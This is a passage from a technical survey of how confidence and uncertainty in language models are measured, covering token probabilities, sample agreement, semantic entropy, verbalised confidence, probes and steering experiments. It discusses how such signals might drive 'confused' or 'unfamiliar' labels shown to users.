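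Researchers disagree about whether confusion is epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. Fan and colleagues treat confusion and ignorance as two parts of epistemic uncertainty, while Hüllermeier and Waegeman classify conflict between overlapping classes as aleatoric and keep "epistemic" for regions with little data. Both positions make sense for some images. A network may confuse huskies with wolves because it has seen too few of either, and more training images would then help. They would not help if the photograph is too blurred for anyone to tell. The confusion score could be 0.72 in both cases, so clinicians who see only the label "confused" cannot know whether a better model or a better picture would resolve the case.

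## Benchmarks of signals read from a language model's output

Evidential networks and ensembles need special training, and most work on them assumes a fixed list of classes. A chatbot user gets free text and, at best, the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers compute four kinds of confidence score from this output: token probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, semantic entropy and verbalised confidence.

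Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, use a question that suits all four: who was the prime minister of Canada in 1920? Robert Borden held the office until July, when Arthur Meighen took over, so a model can give either name with some justification.

### Token probabilities

To get one score for a reply of m tokens, Nan and colleagues take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

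confidence = exp((1/m) × Σ ln pᵢ)

If the reply is "Robert Borden", with a probability of 0.55 for the first token and 0.99 for the second, the score is the square root of 0.55 × 0.99, or 0.74. The second token is nearly certain given the first, so it raises the score without adding evidence for Borden over Meighen.

This score can be computed without generating anything beyond the reply, but it requires the token probabilities, which many companies withhold. A developer can instead have an open model score the closed model's text. That score measures the open model's uncertainty about the text, which may differ from that of the model that wrote it (*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, 2026).

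The probabilities can also be far too high. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and a model tries to pick it out from 24. GPT-4.1 gave its chosen piece an average probability of 0.97 and was right 53% of the time. Temperature scaling lowered the average to 0.53 and the ECE from 0.44 to 0.16. However, it needed a temperature of 16.5, and the AUROC stayed poor (0.64 before, 0.62 after).

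In very small models, the signal can disappear. *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Mudgal, 2026) tested models of up to about a billion parameters on five sets of questions. In 32 of the 35 combinations of model and question set, the average token entropy was below 0.01 bits for both right and wrong answers. The models answered with just "A" or "Yes", at a probability above 0.999.

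Entropy can be lower for errors than for other answers. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a model that takes images and writes out its reasoning before it answers. One benchmark, POPE, asks whether a given object is in a photograph, and a false positive is a "yes" for an object that isn't there. A useful warning signal would be higher for false positives than for other answers, but entropy's AUROC was 0.392, worse than chance. On HallusionBench, which uses illusions, edited images and charts, the AUROC was 0.726. A designer who chose entropy because of its HallusionBench result would have given users misleading warnings on POPE.

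Singal attributes this to the model being more confident when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no", whether or not it is right. Every false positive is a "yes", while the answers it is compared with include all the low-confidence "no"s. Comparing only "yes" answers removes this effect, but the AUROC is then 0.492, no better than chance. A sister model that answers without written reasoning reached 0.899 on the same comparison. By the time the reasoning model writes "yes", its reasoning has usually determined the answer, so little uncertainty is left in the final token.

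The entropy of the reasoning itself did better, with an AUROC of 0.647. The collapse also depends on the model's training, since GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking still had an AUROC of 0.716 for the answer, and had 0.759 for the reasoning. These figures are rough because the two reasoning models made only 34 and 35 false positives.

### Agreement and semantic entropy

Agreement among repeated replies is easier to explain to a user. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so its replies to the same question can differ. The share of replies that give the most common answer serves as the confidence. If six of ten replies name Borden, the confidence is 0.6.

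Semantic entropy uses the whole spread of answers. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it as follows:

1. Sample several answers, ten in their main tests.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other. A language model or a specialised program judges this.
3. Take each group's share of the sample as its probability. (Where token probabilities are available, they can weight the groups instead, with similar results.)
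4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose the ten replies, in various wordings, name Borden six times, Meighen three times and Mackenzie King once. Then

H = −(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) = 0.442 + 0.521 + 0.332 ≈ 1.30 bits

If ten sampled answers all had different wordings, the entropy computed on their exact text would be log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, the highest possible value for ten samples. It would still be 3.32 bits if all ten answers named Borden, but the semantic entropy would then be zero.

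Agreement alone doesn't show how the remaining samples are divided. Ten samples split 6–4 or 6–1–1–1–1 both give a confidence of 0.6, but the entropy is 0.97 bits for the first split and 1.77 bits for the second. The first looks like confusion between two answers, and the second more like ignorance. A designer who keeps the group sizes could apply the same kind of rule as for the three birds and show "confused between Borden and Meighen" when two groups hold nearly all the samples.

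Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models on five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy on the exact text and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the model's hidden states. For longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies. They split each biography into separate claims, generated questions that each claim would answer, and sampled new answers to those questions.

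The method needs only text, so it works with any chatbot, but it multiplies the computation required. Mudgal's system, which samples five answers and passes uncertain questions to a larger model, used around 640 tokens per question, compared with 2 to 120 for a single answer. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) offers a statistical estimate that takes less computation, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains probes to approximate semantic entropy from hidden states.

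In one of Mudgal's examples, the extra tokens used for sampling revealed uncertainty that token entropy missed. A half-billion-parameter Qwen model answered "D" with a token entropy of zero. Five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits, so the system passed the question to a larger model, which answered correctly. Mudgal's main accuracy gains are harder to interpret. On one question set, accuracy rose from 20% to 65%, but the system sent 80% of the questions to a much better model, and sending a random 80% would probably have helped a lot too.

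Grouping answers by meaning can introduce mistakes. A model that was asked when a broadcaster launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". Farquhar and colleagues' method treated these as different meanings, so it flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

The more serious weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses consistent errors. It detects what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, wrong answers that change from one sample to the next. If a model has learned a common misconception from its training data, all ten samples may repeat it, and the entropy is then zero. In Mudgal's tests, Gemma3-1B repeated the same wrong answers on all five sets, so the system had no signal to seek help.

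### Verbalised confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability along with its answer. This uses a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot that follows instructions. But the model generates the number as text, like the rest of the reply, and nothing in the procedure ties it to the model's other signals.

Asking chatbots to state their confidence worked better than many researchers had expected. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested chatbots trained on human feedback, which tends to spoil the calibration of token probabilities because it rewards the replies people prefer. For ChatGPT on trivia questions, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.140 for the model's estimated probabilities and 0.068 for the stated ones. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, helped further on harder questions, lowering the ECE on science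 exam questions from 0.234 to 0.065. The results were less favourable for Claude 1 and Llama 2.

For the closed models, Tian and colleagues compared stated confidence with the agreement score, although people often cite their result as evidence that stated confidence beats token probabilities. Those models' token probabilities were not available, so they estimated them by sampling ten answers and taking the share of the most common one. Stated confidence also mostly improved calibration. On the same trivia questions, a measure of how well the scores rank answers rose only from 0.869 to 0.879.

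Two later comparisons of verbalised confidence and agreement between sampled answers had opposite results. Nan and colleagues used ten samples per question. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) used three extra samples and newer models.

| Study | Model | Questions | AUROC, verbalised | AUROC, agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
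| Nan and colleagues | Llama3-8B | School mathematics | 0.636 | 0.891 |
| Nan and colleagues | Llama3-8B | Web search questions | 0.613 | 0.745 |
| Nan and colleagues | GPT-4o | School mathematics | 0.663 | 0.824 |
| Nan and colleagues | GPT-4o | Web search questions | 0.641 | 0.693 |
| Meyer and colleagues | DeepSeek Flash | Trivia | 0.956 | 0.765 |
| Meyer and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | Trivia | 0.937 | 0.790 |

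Newer models may state their confidence better, but each study's design also favours the method that won in it. Three samples allow only four agreement scores, so many answers tie. Meyer and colleagues also matched the text of answers against a list of accepted forms, without grouping them by meaning, so two correct answers in different words could count as disagreement. Their models made only nine and eight errors in 99 questions. The table supports verbalised confidence as a good first choice for a current model on factual questions, but not a general ranking of the two methods.

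Meyer and colleagues' more robust finding is that all three extra samples repeated the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. A display based on agreement between samples would have marked these errors as certain.

They also kept each answer fixed and asked about it in different ways. In one prompt they asked for the probability that the answer was right, and in another for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 1. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.80. For those answers, rewording the hidden prompt would have changed the label a user saw from "confident" to "uncertain", or the reverse.

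Errors in the answer key can also distort these tests. One key entry credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model correctly answered eight. When the key marks a confident correct answer wrong, the model appears overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked by hand the answers marked wrong, and measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet. They did not check the answers marked correct, so any errors among those remain in the data.

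Results are much worse on harder material. *ConfidenceBench* gave 15 models 200 unpublished questions with four options each. A model that guessed at random and always reported 25% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 did worse than that. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, and nearly all its stated confidences were either near 25% or above 80%. Some questions could only be answered by someone who had been there, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a given day. On those, the better models reported about 25% confidence, which was if anything too low.

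*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6-sol gave almost all its answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence was about 98, but about 82% of its answers were right. With so little variation, a display with two or three labels would show "confident" nearly every time. The scores from Anthropic's Fable 5 varied more and were better calibrated.

How well a model's stated confidence predicts correctness depends heavily on the task. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) had six frontier models judge authorship. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra estimate its chance of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis and then attempt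 87 of them. The estimates ranked its successes above its failures with an AUROC of 0.714. This is respectable because the set included only conjectures the model had given at least an even chance, and a narrow range of scores makes ranking harder.

### Whether the words match the measurements

Most replies contain no number, only wording that sounds more or less sure. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether that wording follows a model's measured confidence. A second language model rated how decisive each step of the written reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. They compared this with three measurements of confidence, one that uses hidden states, one from token probabilities, and one from resampling each step ten times. The faithfulness of a step is

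1 − |decisiveness − measured confidence|

so a step that sounds 0.9 sure when the measured confidence is 0.6 gets 0.7.

Averages for two of the reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, fell between 0.65 and 0.79, depending on the questions and the measurement. These averages are hard to interpret, partly because the three measurements use different scales (one divides a raw score by 8 and caps it at 1). The correlations are more informative. From step to step, decisive wording correlated at 0.45 with token probabilities, 0.21 with the hidden-state measure and 0.16 with resampling. "The model's actual confidence" therefore has no single value that the wording could match.

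Training a model to reason at length changed its wording more than its measured confidence. Gani and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-8B with a version fine-tuned on long worked solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of the wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence measured from the hidden states rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The fine-tuned version wrote more hesitation and self-correction, but readers would have been wrong to take these as signs of real doubt. Prompts that had improved the match between wording and measured confidence in ordinary chat models made almost no difference.

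Faithful wording is not always better for the user. On a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B got 11% right. Its wording scored 0.55 for decisiveness, while the hidden-state measure was 0.82. The hesitant wording was unfaithful but closer to the model's accuracy, so making it match the hidden-state measure would have made the replies more misleading.

### Ambiguous question or missing knowledge

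A user can't tell from a single score whether to clarify an ambiguous question or consult another source because the model lacks the knowledge. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested whether existing scores respond sensibly to both problems. It covered 16 methods and five models, using 539 questions with three versions of each: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers, and one too vague to answer without clarification. Results are on a scale where 1 means that the score perfectly ranks good answers above bad ones and 0 means that the order is random.

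| Signal | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear and vague questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Agreement | 0.511 | 0.386 | 0.358 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Verbalised confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

The two kinds of difficulty affect the scores in opposite ways. A model asked to name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War might name each half the time. Its semantic entropy would then be 1 bit, and a display would report confusion even though every answer is right. When a question was vague, the models hardly ever asked for clarification. They chose one interpretation and repeated it, so their scores indicated confidence when the user needed a warning.

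The verbalised figures are averages over very different models. On questions with one right answer, GPT-4.1 reached 0.855 and Llama-3.1-8B only 0.427.

Nan and colleagues try to identify the cause of the uncertainty from the replies. They sample ten replies to each question, keep the questions whose replies have high entropy, and ask a second language model whether the cause is an ambiguous question, missing knowledge, or both. In the Canadian example, the replies mention that the office changed hands in July, which suggests that "in 1920" is the ambiguous part of the question. In another example, the replies split five to five on the energy changes in a torch, because half of them wrongly treated a battery as a store of electrical rather than chemical energy. An even split has an entropy of 1 bit in both cases, but the first user should name a month and the second should look up how batteries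 work.

No answer key exists for such diagnoses, so Nan and colleagues tested them indirectly by rewriting each question more clearly and measuring how far the entropy fell. If the diagnoses are right, entropy should fall most for questions diagnosed as ambiguous. For Llama3-8B on questions chosen for their ambiguity, it fell by 37.1% when the diagnosis was ambiguity, 28.1% when it was both ambiguity and missing knowledge, and 24.3% when it was missing knowledge alone. The order was the same for a second model and a second set of questions, though for GPT-3.5 on science questions the range was only 27.7% to 23.7%. This is evidence that the diagnoses carry some information, but the groups overlap too much for a display to present a diagnosis as fact.

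In a more practical test of the diagnosis of missing knowledge, the second model named the missing concept and a web search supplied a short passage about it. GPT-4o's accuracy on uncertain physics questions rose from 29.6% to 72.2%, but Llama3-8B's rose only from 28.3% to 34.8%. Many of the remaining errors came from mistakes in multi-step calculation, which a background passage does not fix. The gain also doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct, since a search on a related topic might have helped too. The method takes a lot of computation, with ten replies and up to two rounds of analysis per question.

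### Asking or acting

A model that sees several possible meanings in a user's request could ask which one the user intended. Poelitz and colleagues measured how often models ask in their puzzle game, where "the pink piece" may fit several of the 24 pieces. They separately asked each model for its degree of belief in every piece and computed the entropy of those beliefs. For GPT-4.1, the belief in the chosen piece had an ECE of 0.15, far better than that of the raw token probabilities, but its AUROC of 0.65 was no better than theirs.

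Vaguer instructions raised the entropy, as they should. Between the most specific and the vaguest wording, the error rate rose from 0% to 77% and the entropy rose from about 1.9 to 4.0 bits, out of a maximum of 4.6.

Adding similar-looking pieces to the board, by contrast, raised errors from 19% to 50% but hardly changed the entropy. With images of the board, the model's top choice changed in 38% of turns, and 79% of these changes were to a look-alike. The model gave the new piece almost as much probability as it had given the old one. A label such as "confused between these two pieces" would clearly fit these cases, but the signal needed to produce it was missing.

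The models seldom asked for clarification. With images, GPT-4.1 did so in 3.5% of turns, GPT-5.5 in 6.2% and GPT-5 in 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were at least somewhat well placed. It asked in 22.3% of the turns where the player in the original recording had chosen wrongly and 11.1% of those where the player had chosen correctly. Asking for help whenever entropy was above its median would have caught 57% to 68% of the wrong choices, but also interrupted 41% to 48% of the right ones.

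### Training models to state calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a wild guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, make the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtract the Brier score from the reward:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 or 0. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model states 100%, its average reward is 0.3 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4. If it states 30%, the average is 0.09, the best it can get with that answer. In general, an honest statement about an answer with probability p earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

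The logarithmic score, another standard measure, lacks this property. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with an honest confidence of 50%, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer given with 0% confidence earns 0, so training would favor the wrong answer.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs so that the model would often lack information. They then tested it on six other sets:

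| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC | ECE | Accuracy, other sets | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The new reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks the error was still 0.21, too high for a display that shows percentages. An AUROC of 0.68 or 0.69 also means that many wrong answers get higher confidence than right ones. In a second experiment, on mathematics, first training the model on worked examples of uncertainty gave the best calibration but noticeably lowered accuracy on other subjects.

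Other researchers have built on the same idea. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a version of the Brier score in ordinary fine-tuning, so that the model learns to write the number closest to its chance of being right. *RL-ARC* (2026) rewards confidence stated during the reasoning as well as with the final answer. Even with a calibrated number, the user still does not know what the other candidate answers are. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) trains models to reason about a distribution of possible answers, which is closer to what a "confused between" label requires.

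## Experiments on signals inside the network

When a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, comparing its replies cannot reveal the mistake, but its hidden states might. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics question on which a half-billion-parameter Qwen model repeated one wrong answer. Its semantic entropy, a measure of how much replies differ in meaning, was therefore low, but its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

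Liang and colleagues distinguish four points at which to measure a language model's uncertainty: the updates that individual components add to the hidden state, the hidden state itself, the token probabilities, and the meanings of the finished answers. The model computes each from the one before and loses some information at every step, but the earliest point is not always the best one to measure. When the model worded its answers to an opinion question in many different ways, only comparing their meanings showed that it always took the same view.

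### How a probe works

Nobody can look at the thousands of numbers in a hidden state and see doubt. A *probe* is a small classifier that reads one property from them. Researchers usually build one as follows:

1. Collect inputs with a known label, such as "contains an error" or "contains no error".
2. Run the network on each input and record the hidden state at one layer, often at the last token.
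3. Fit a weight for each number in the hidden state, so that the weighted sum is high for one label and low for the other. The network itself stays as it was.
4. Test the probe on inputs held back from the fitting, and repeat for every layer to find the best one.

The probe's score is

score = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the hidden state, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Take an imaginary hidden state of only two numbers, 1.2 and −0.5, with weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −0.4. The sum is 2.4 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 1.5, and the score is 0.82.

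Most researchers deliberately limit the probe to a weighted sum of the network's activations, which can only detect a property that the network already represents along one direction. A more powerful classifier might instead compute the property from other information in the activations.

A high AUROC on held-out inputs shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that later layers use it. For instance, a hidden state might record the length of a question without that length affecting the answer.

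### Changing a direction to test for use

To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the hidden state and watch the output. The commonest method, steering, adds a multiple of the direction:

h′ = h + αv

The vector v is often the average hidden state for cases with the property minus the average for cases without it, and α sets the strength. Two other methods are ablation, which removes the part of the hidden state that lies along v, and patching, which copies in values from another run. If the output changes as predicted, and random directions of the same size have little effect, the computation depends on that direction.

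Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence drives a model's decision to answer or decline. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline far better than question difficulty did.

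The steering experiment used Gemma 3 27B because its hidden states can be inspected. The researchers took 25 correct answers with high confidence and 25 with low confidence, averaged the hidden states for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when its hidden state was pushed towards low confidence, and on 7.0% when it was pushed towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% in the first case and 53.7% in the second.

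Part of this effect follows from how Kumaran and colleagues defined confidence. They used the gap between the best answer's probability and the probability of abstaining, so their direction partly encodes a readiness to abstain. The result is still much better evidence that the network uses the direction than a probe could give, and the abstention rate changed steadily with the amount of the direction added.

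### The Knowing-Saying Gap

Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, tested whether a probe can warn of a mistake that isn't acknowledged in the model's output. They wrote 1,400 worked traces for 500 generated arithmetic problems of two to four steps. In 500 traces the earlier steps are correct, and in the other 900 one earlier step contains a planted error. There are five kinds of error: an off-by-one result, a result ten times too large, a wrong unit, a wrong operation, and a percentage taken the wrong way round (such as 30% instead of 70%). The steps after the error use the wrong value, as they would in a real chain of reasoning.

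Researchers trained a probe on each of five model variants to tell traces with a planted error from matching traces without one. They then checked whether each probe also predicted failure, meaning a final answer that was wrong with the planted error but right without it.

| Model | Probe, planted error (AUROC) | Probe, wrong final answer (AUROC) | Best output score, planted error (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
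| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.49 | 0.574 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.53 | 0.622 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.51 | 0.587 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.47 | 0.637 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking mode | 0.989 | 0.50 | 0.694 |

The detection result held up in two checks. Holding out whole problems from training changed the AUROC by at most 0.003. When Goel and colleagues trained the probe on four kinds of error and tested it on the fifth, the AUROC stayed above 0.91 every time, so the probe had learned more than the surface features of each kind.

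The failure result is not very surprising, because every trace in that test contains a planted error. A good error detector would give them all high scores, leaving little difference to rank them by. A probe trained to predict failure might do better. The test is also small. The models solved only 23% to 31% of the problems even when the earlier steps were correct, and the percentages for Qwen3-4B fit a sample of 86 problems with 25 solved. If that was the sample, at most 25 planted errors could have turned a right answer into a wrong one, which is too few to rule out a weak signal.

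The models' words were no help. None of the four standard variants hedged in any of its 258 replies. When Goel and colleagues asked for a confidence score, the replies collapsed to two values, one at each end of the scale, and the answers in the two groups were wrong about equally often. In thinking mode, where Qwen3-4B writes out its reasoning first, the probe worked just as well, but accuracy with a planted error fell from 27.9% to 1.2%. (The replies averaged about 90 tokens, which is very short for written reasoning, so some of them may simply have been cut off.)

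Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger repairs. On 65 traces with Qwen2.5-3B, regenerating the suspect earlier step corrected 21 wrong answers but made 16 right ones wrong. Sampling four continuations and keeping the one with the lowest probe score corrected four and made one wrong, using roughly ten times the normal amount of computation. Regenerating the step also cut the share of traces that set off the probe from at least 96% to between 32% and 39%, but accuracy didn't improve to match. The direction that the probe reads therefore probably doesn't cause the wrong answers, and Goel and colleagues claim only that the information can be decoded.

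If a designer connected this probe to a light labelled "confused", the light would come on when an earlier step is wrong, but it would not show in which of those cases the final answer is wrong too. The label would also be inaccurate, since a planted error is not a tie between two answers. "An earlier step may contain a mistake" would be accurate and would show the user where to look.

Even that light could give mostly false warnings. If one step in a hundred followed an error, and the light came on for 96% of those steps and 4% of the others, only about a fifth of its warnings would be justified. Errors are likely to be far rarer in a careful user's spreadsheet than in the experiment, where they were planted.

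### Confusion that builds up

In an arithmetic trace, the probe has one error to find. A robot or game-playing agent makes predictions continually, so a run of poor ones could be a warning. Aadithiyan (2026), in *Reading the Room*, calls such a run "confusion", a word that can also mean a tie between answers.

The experiment used a small version of DreamerV3, a *world model*, which predicts what an agent will observe next so that the agent can try out actions in simulation. Aadithiyan trained it on simulated control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a cart, and then fitted a probe to its hidden state. The main test compared two groups of moments with the same current surprise (the gap between what the model expected and what it observed) but a ninefold difference in how badly the model reconstructed the scene. A second test compared how well the probe detected unfamiliar inputs with the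 performance of an ensemble of five world models, whose disagreement should indicate novelty.

| Signal | AUROC, surprise held equal | AUROC, unfamiliar input |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the hidden state | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Disagreement in the ensemble | 0.55 | 0.97 |

Each signal did well where the other was close to guesswork, so on this task they measure different things. A discounted count of recent surprises reproduces most of what the probe reads:

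C = Σ 0.95ⁱ × (1 if surprise was above its median i steps ago, otherwise 0)

Each surprising step adds 1 to the count, and that contribution shrinks by 5% with every later step. Three surprising steps in a row therefore contribute 1 + 0.95 + 0.90 = 2.85 at the last of them, but only 1.02 twenty steps later. This count accounts for 80% of the variation in the probe's score, compared with 52% for current surprise alone.

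Aadithiyan also argues that the network uses the signal, but the evidence is weak. Removing the probe's direction from the hidden state changed the probe's score more than removing any of 50 random directions did. The probe reads that direction, though, so its score was bound to change. The error in the network's next prediction is a better test of whether the network uses the signal, and it did not clearly change in any of five training runs.

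The separation from novelty also varies across tasks. In the main test, the probe's AUROC was 0.62 to 0.67 for a reaching arm but 0.32 to 0.40 for a pendulum, where it ranked cases in the wrong order more often than not. Aadithiyan attributes the pendulum result to the test, because poor reconstruction goes with slightly fewer recent surprises on that task. But the same is true for the reaching arm, where the AUROC is above 0.5.

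The score was somewhat useful for deciding when an agent should stop simulating and take a real observation. With observations allowed at 30% of steps, it caught more of the surprising moments than reconstruction error did on the pole and pendulum tasks, but fewer on the reaching task. Current surprise, which is simpler to compute, did as well as the score or better on two of the three tasks. These results come from a network of about 12 million parameters, while the full-size DreamerV3 has over 200 million.

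### Entropy inside the network

The entropy of a language model's next-token distribution can also be read from its hidden states. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) recorded hidden states from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, grouped them into bands by this entropy, and averaged the states in each band. The averages formed a curve ordered from low to high entropy.

They then steered the hidden state towards each of 20 points on that curve, whose entropies ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the representation controlled the output, the output's entropy should have moved by a similar amount, but it moved by only 0.04 nats in chats and 0.06 on web text. Steering along a representation of surprise (how improbable the latest input token was) did move the output's entropy by roughly the expected amount.

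The comparison is slightly unfair to the entropy representation, since G. and Lindsey steered it only in layers 4 to 20 but steered the surprise representation in layers 0 to 39. Layers after 20 might still use the entropy representation. In the layers they tested, it seems to track entropy without controlling it. That is enough for a display, although a designer with access to the token probabilities could compute the same entropy directly.

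More important for displays, they found that the model's median entropy was 0.02 nats on its own chat replies and 1.74 on web text. A threshold chosen on ordinary documents would therefore mark nearly every chat reply as "confident". Some of the gap exists because the model wrote the replies itself, since its entropy was also lower on them than on other models' replies to the same questions.

### Names the model recognises

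A user who asks about an obscure footballer would want to know whether the model has any facts about that person. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, investigated this with a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites a hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Many of these directions each correspond to one recognisable property.

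"Do I Know This Entity?" (Ferrando et al., 2024) asked the Gemma 2 models for facts about players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. The paper found one direction in the models' activations that was active almost only on known names and another that was active almost only on unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activates the first, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activates the second.

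Steering showed that these directions affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the "unknown" direction in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it also refused a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" direction made it invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. They found that part of the mechanism is that the "unknown" direction reduces attention to the name in the later components that normally retrieve the facts. The edits were around twice the size of the hidden state, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter model.

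Of the internal signals here, this one comes closest to measuring *ignorance*, and a system could read it before the model writes a word. But a model can recognise a name and still lack the fact the user wants, and for a name to count as "known", the model needed to get only two facts about it right. Ferrando and colleagues also found a separate direction, active on text about undisclosed or uncertain matters, that predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.732. Warnings based on it would be useful but would miss many wrong answers.

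A probe for *confusion* would need different training examples. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) compared probes trained on ambiguous questions with probes trained on a model whose knowledge had been artificially impaired. The probes trained on ambiguous questions improved on an ordinary probe in 8 of 12 settings, and those trained on the impaired model did so in 11. A probe learns the kind of uncertainty its labels describe, so a display with both "confused" and "unfamiliar" labels probably needs a separate probe for each, with each probe tested on the other's cases.

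### Why stated confidence runs high

Models' stated confidence is often poor, which is odd if their hidden states hold this much information. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models of 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time. It also cites a finding by Miao and Ungar that the directions for calibration and stated confidence are at right angles, so a hidden state can move along one without moving along the other.

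Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of the network that raise a model's stated confidence. They had two 3-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 99. For each wrong answer, they swapped in the correct one, changed nothing else and had the model rate its confidence again. They kept the cases in which swapping in the correct answer sharply lowered the confidence, and traced which components caused the difference.

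Most of the components that produce the confidence number were in the middle and late layers, and they were largely the same across different sets of questions. Cutting 3,000 of the connections between components, under 0.6% of the total, removed 74% to 79% of the models' preference for high numbers over low ones. The components that retrieve facts are spread over earlier layers as well. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components the network uses to state its confidence are mostly unaffected by whether the answer is right.

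They then weakened the ten most important components while the model was rating its answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the Llama model's ECE fell from 0.570 to 0.020 and its Brier score from 0.495 to 0.161. These gains are large, but a model that is right a fifth of the time could match them by always reporting 20% confidence, which would give an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.160. A slightly gentler edit gave a better Brier score, 0.146, so the ratings probably still vary in a useful way. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the best edits cut the ECE by only 33% for Qwen and 57% for Llama.

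The network seems to compute part of its confidence rating before anyone asks for it. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) disrupted Gemma 3 27B's processing of its answer, then restored the original hidden state at one position at a time. Restoring the position just after the answer brought back part of the stated confidence, while restoring the next position brought back almost none. This suggests that the model stores some information about confidence as the answer ends and retrieves it later, though other mechanisms may also contribute. A probe at that position might measure confidence without asking the model to rate it.

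### Whether text could be enough

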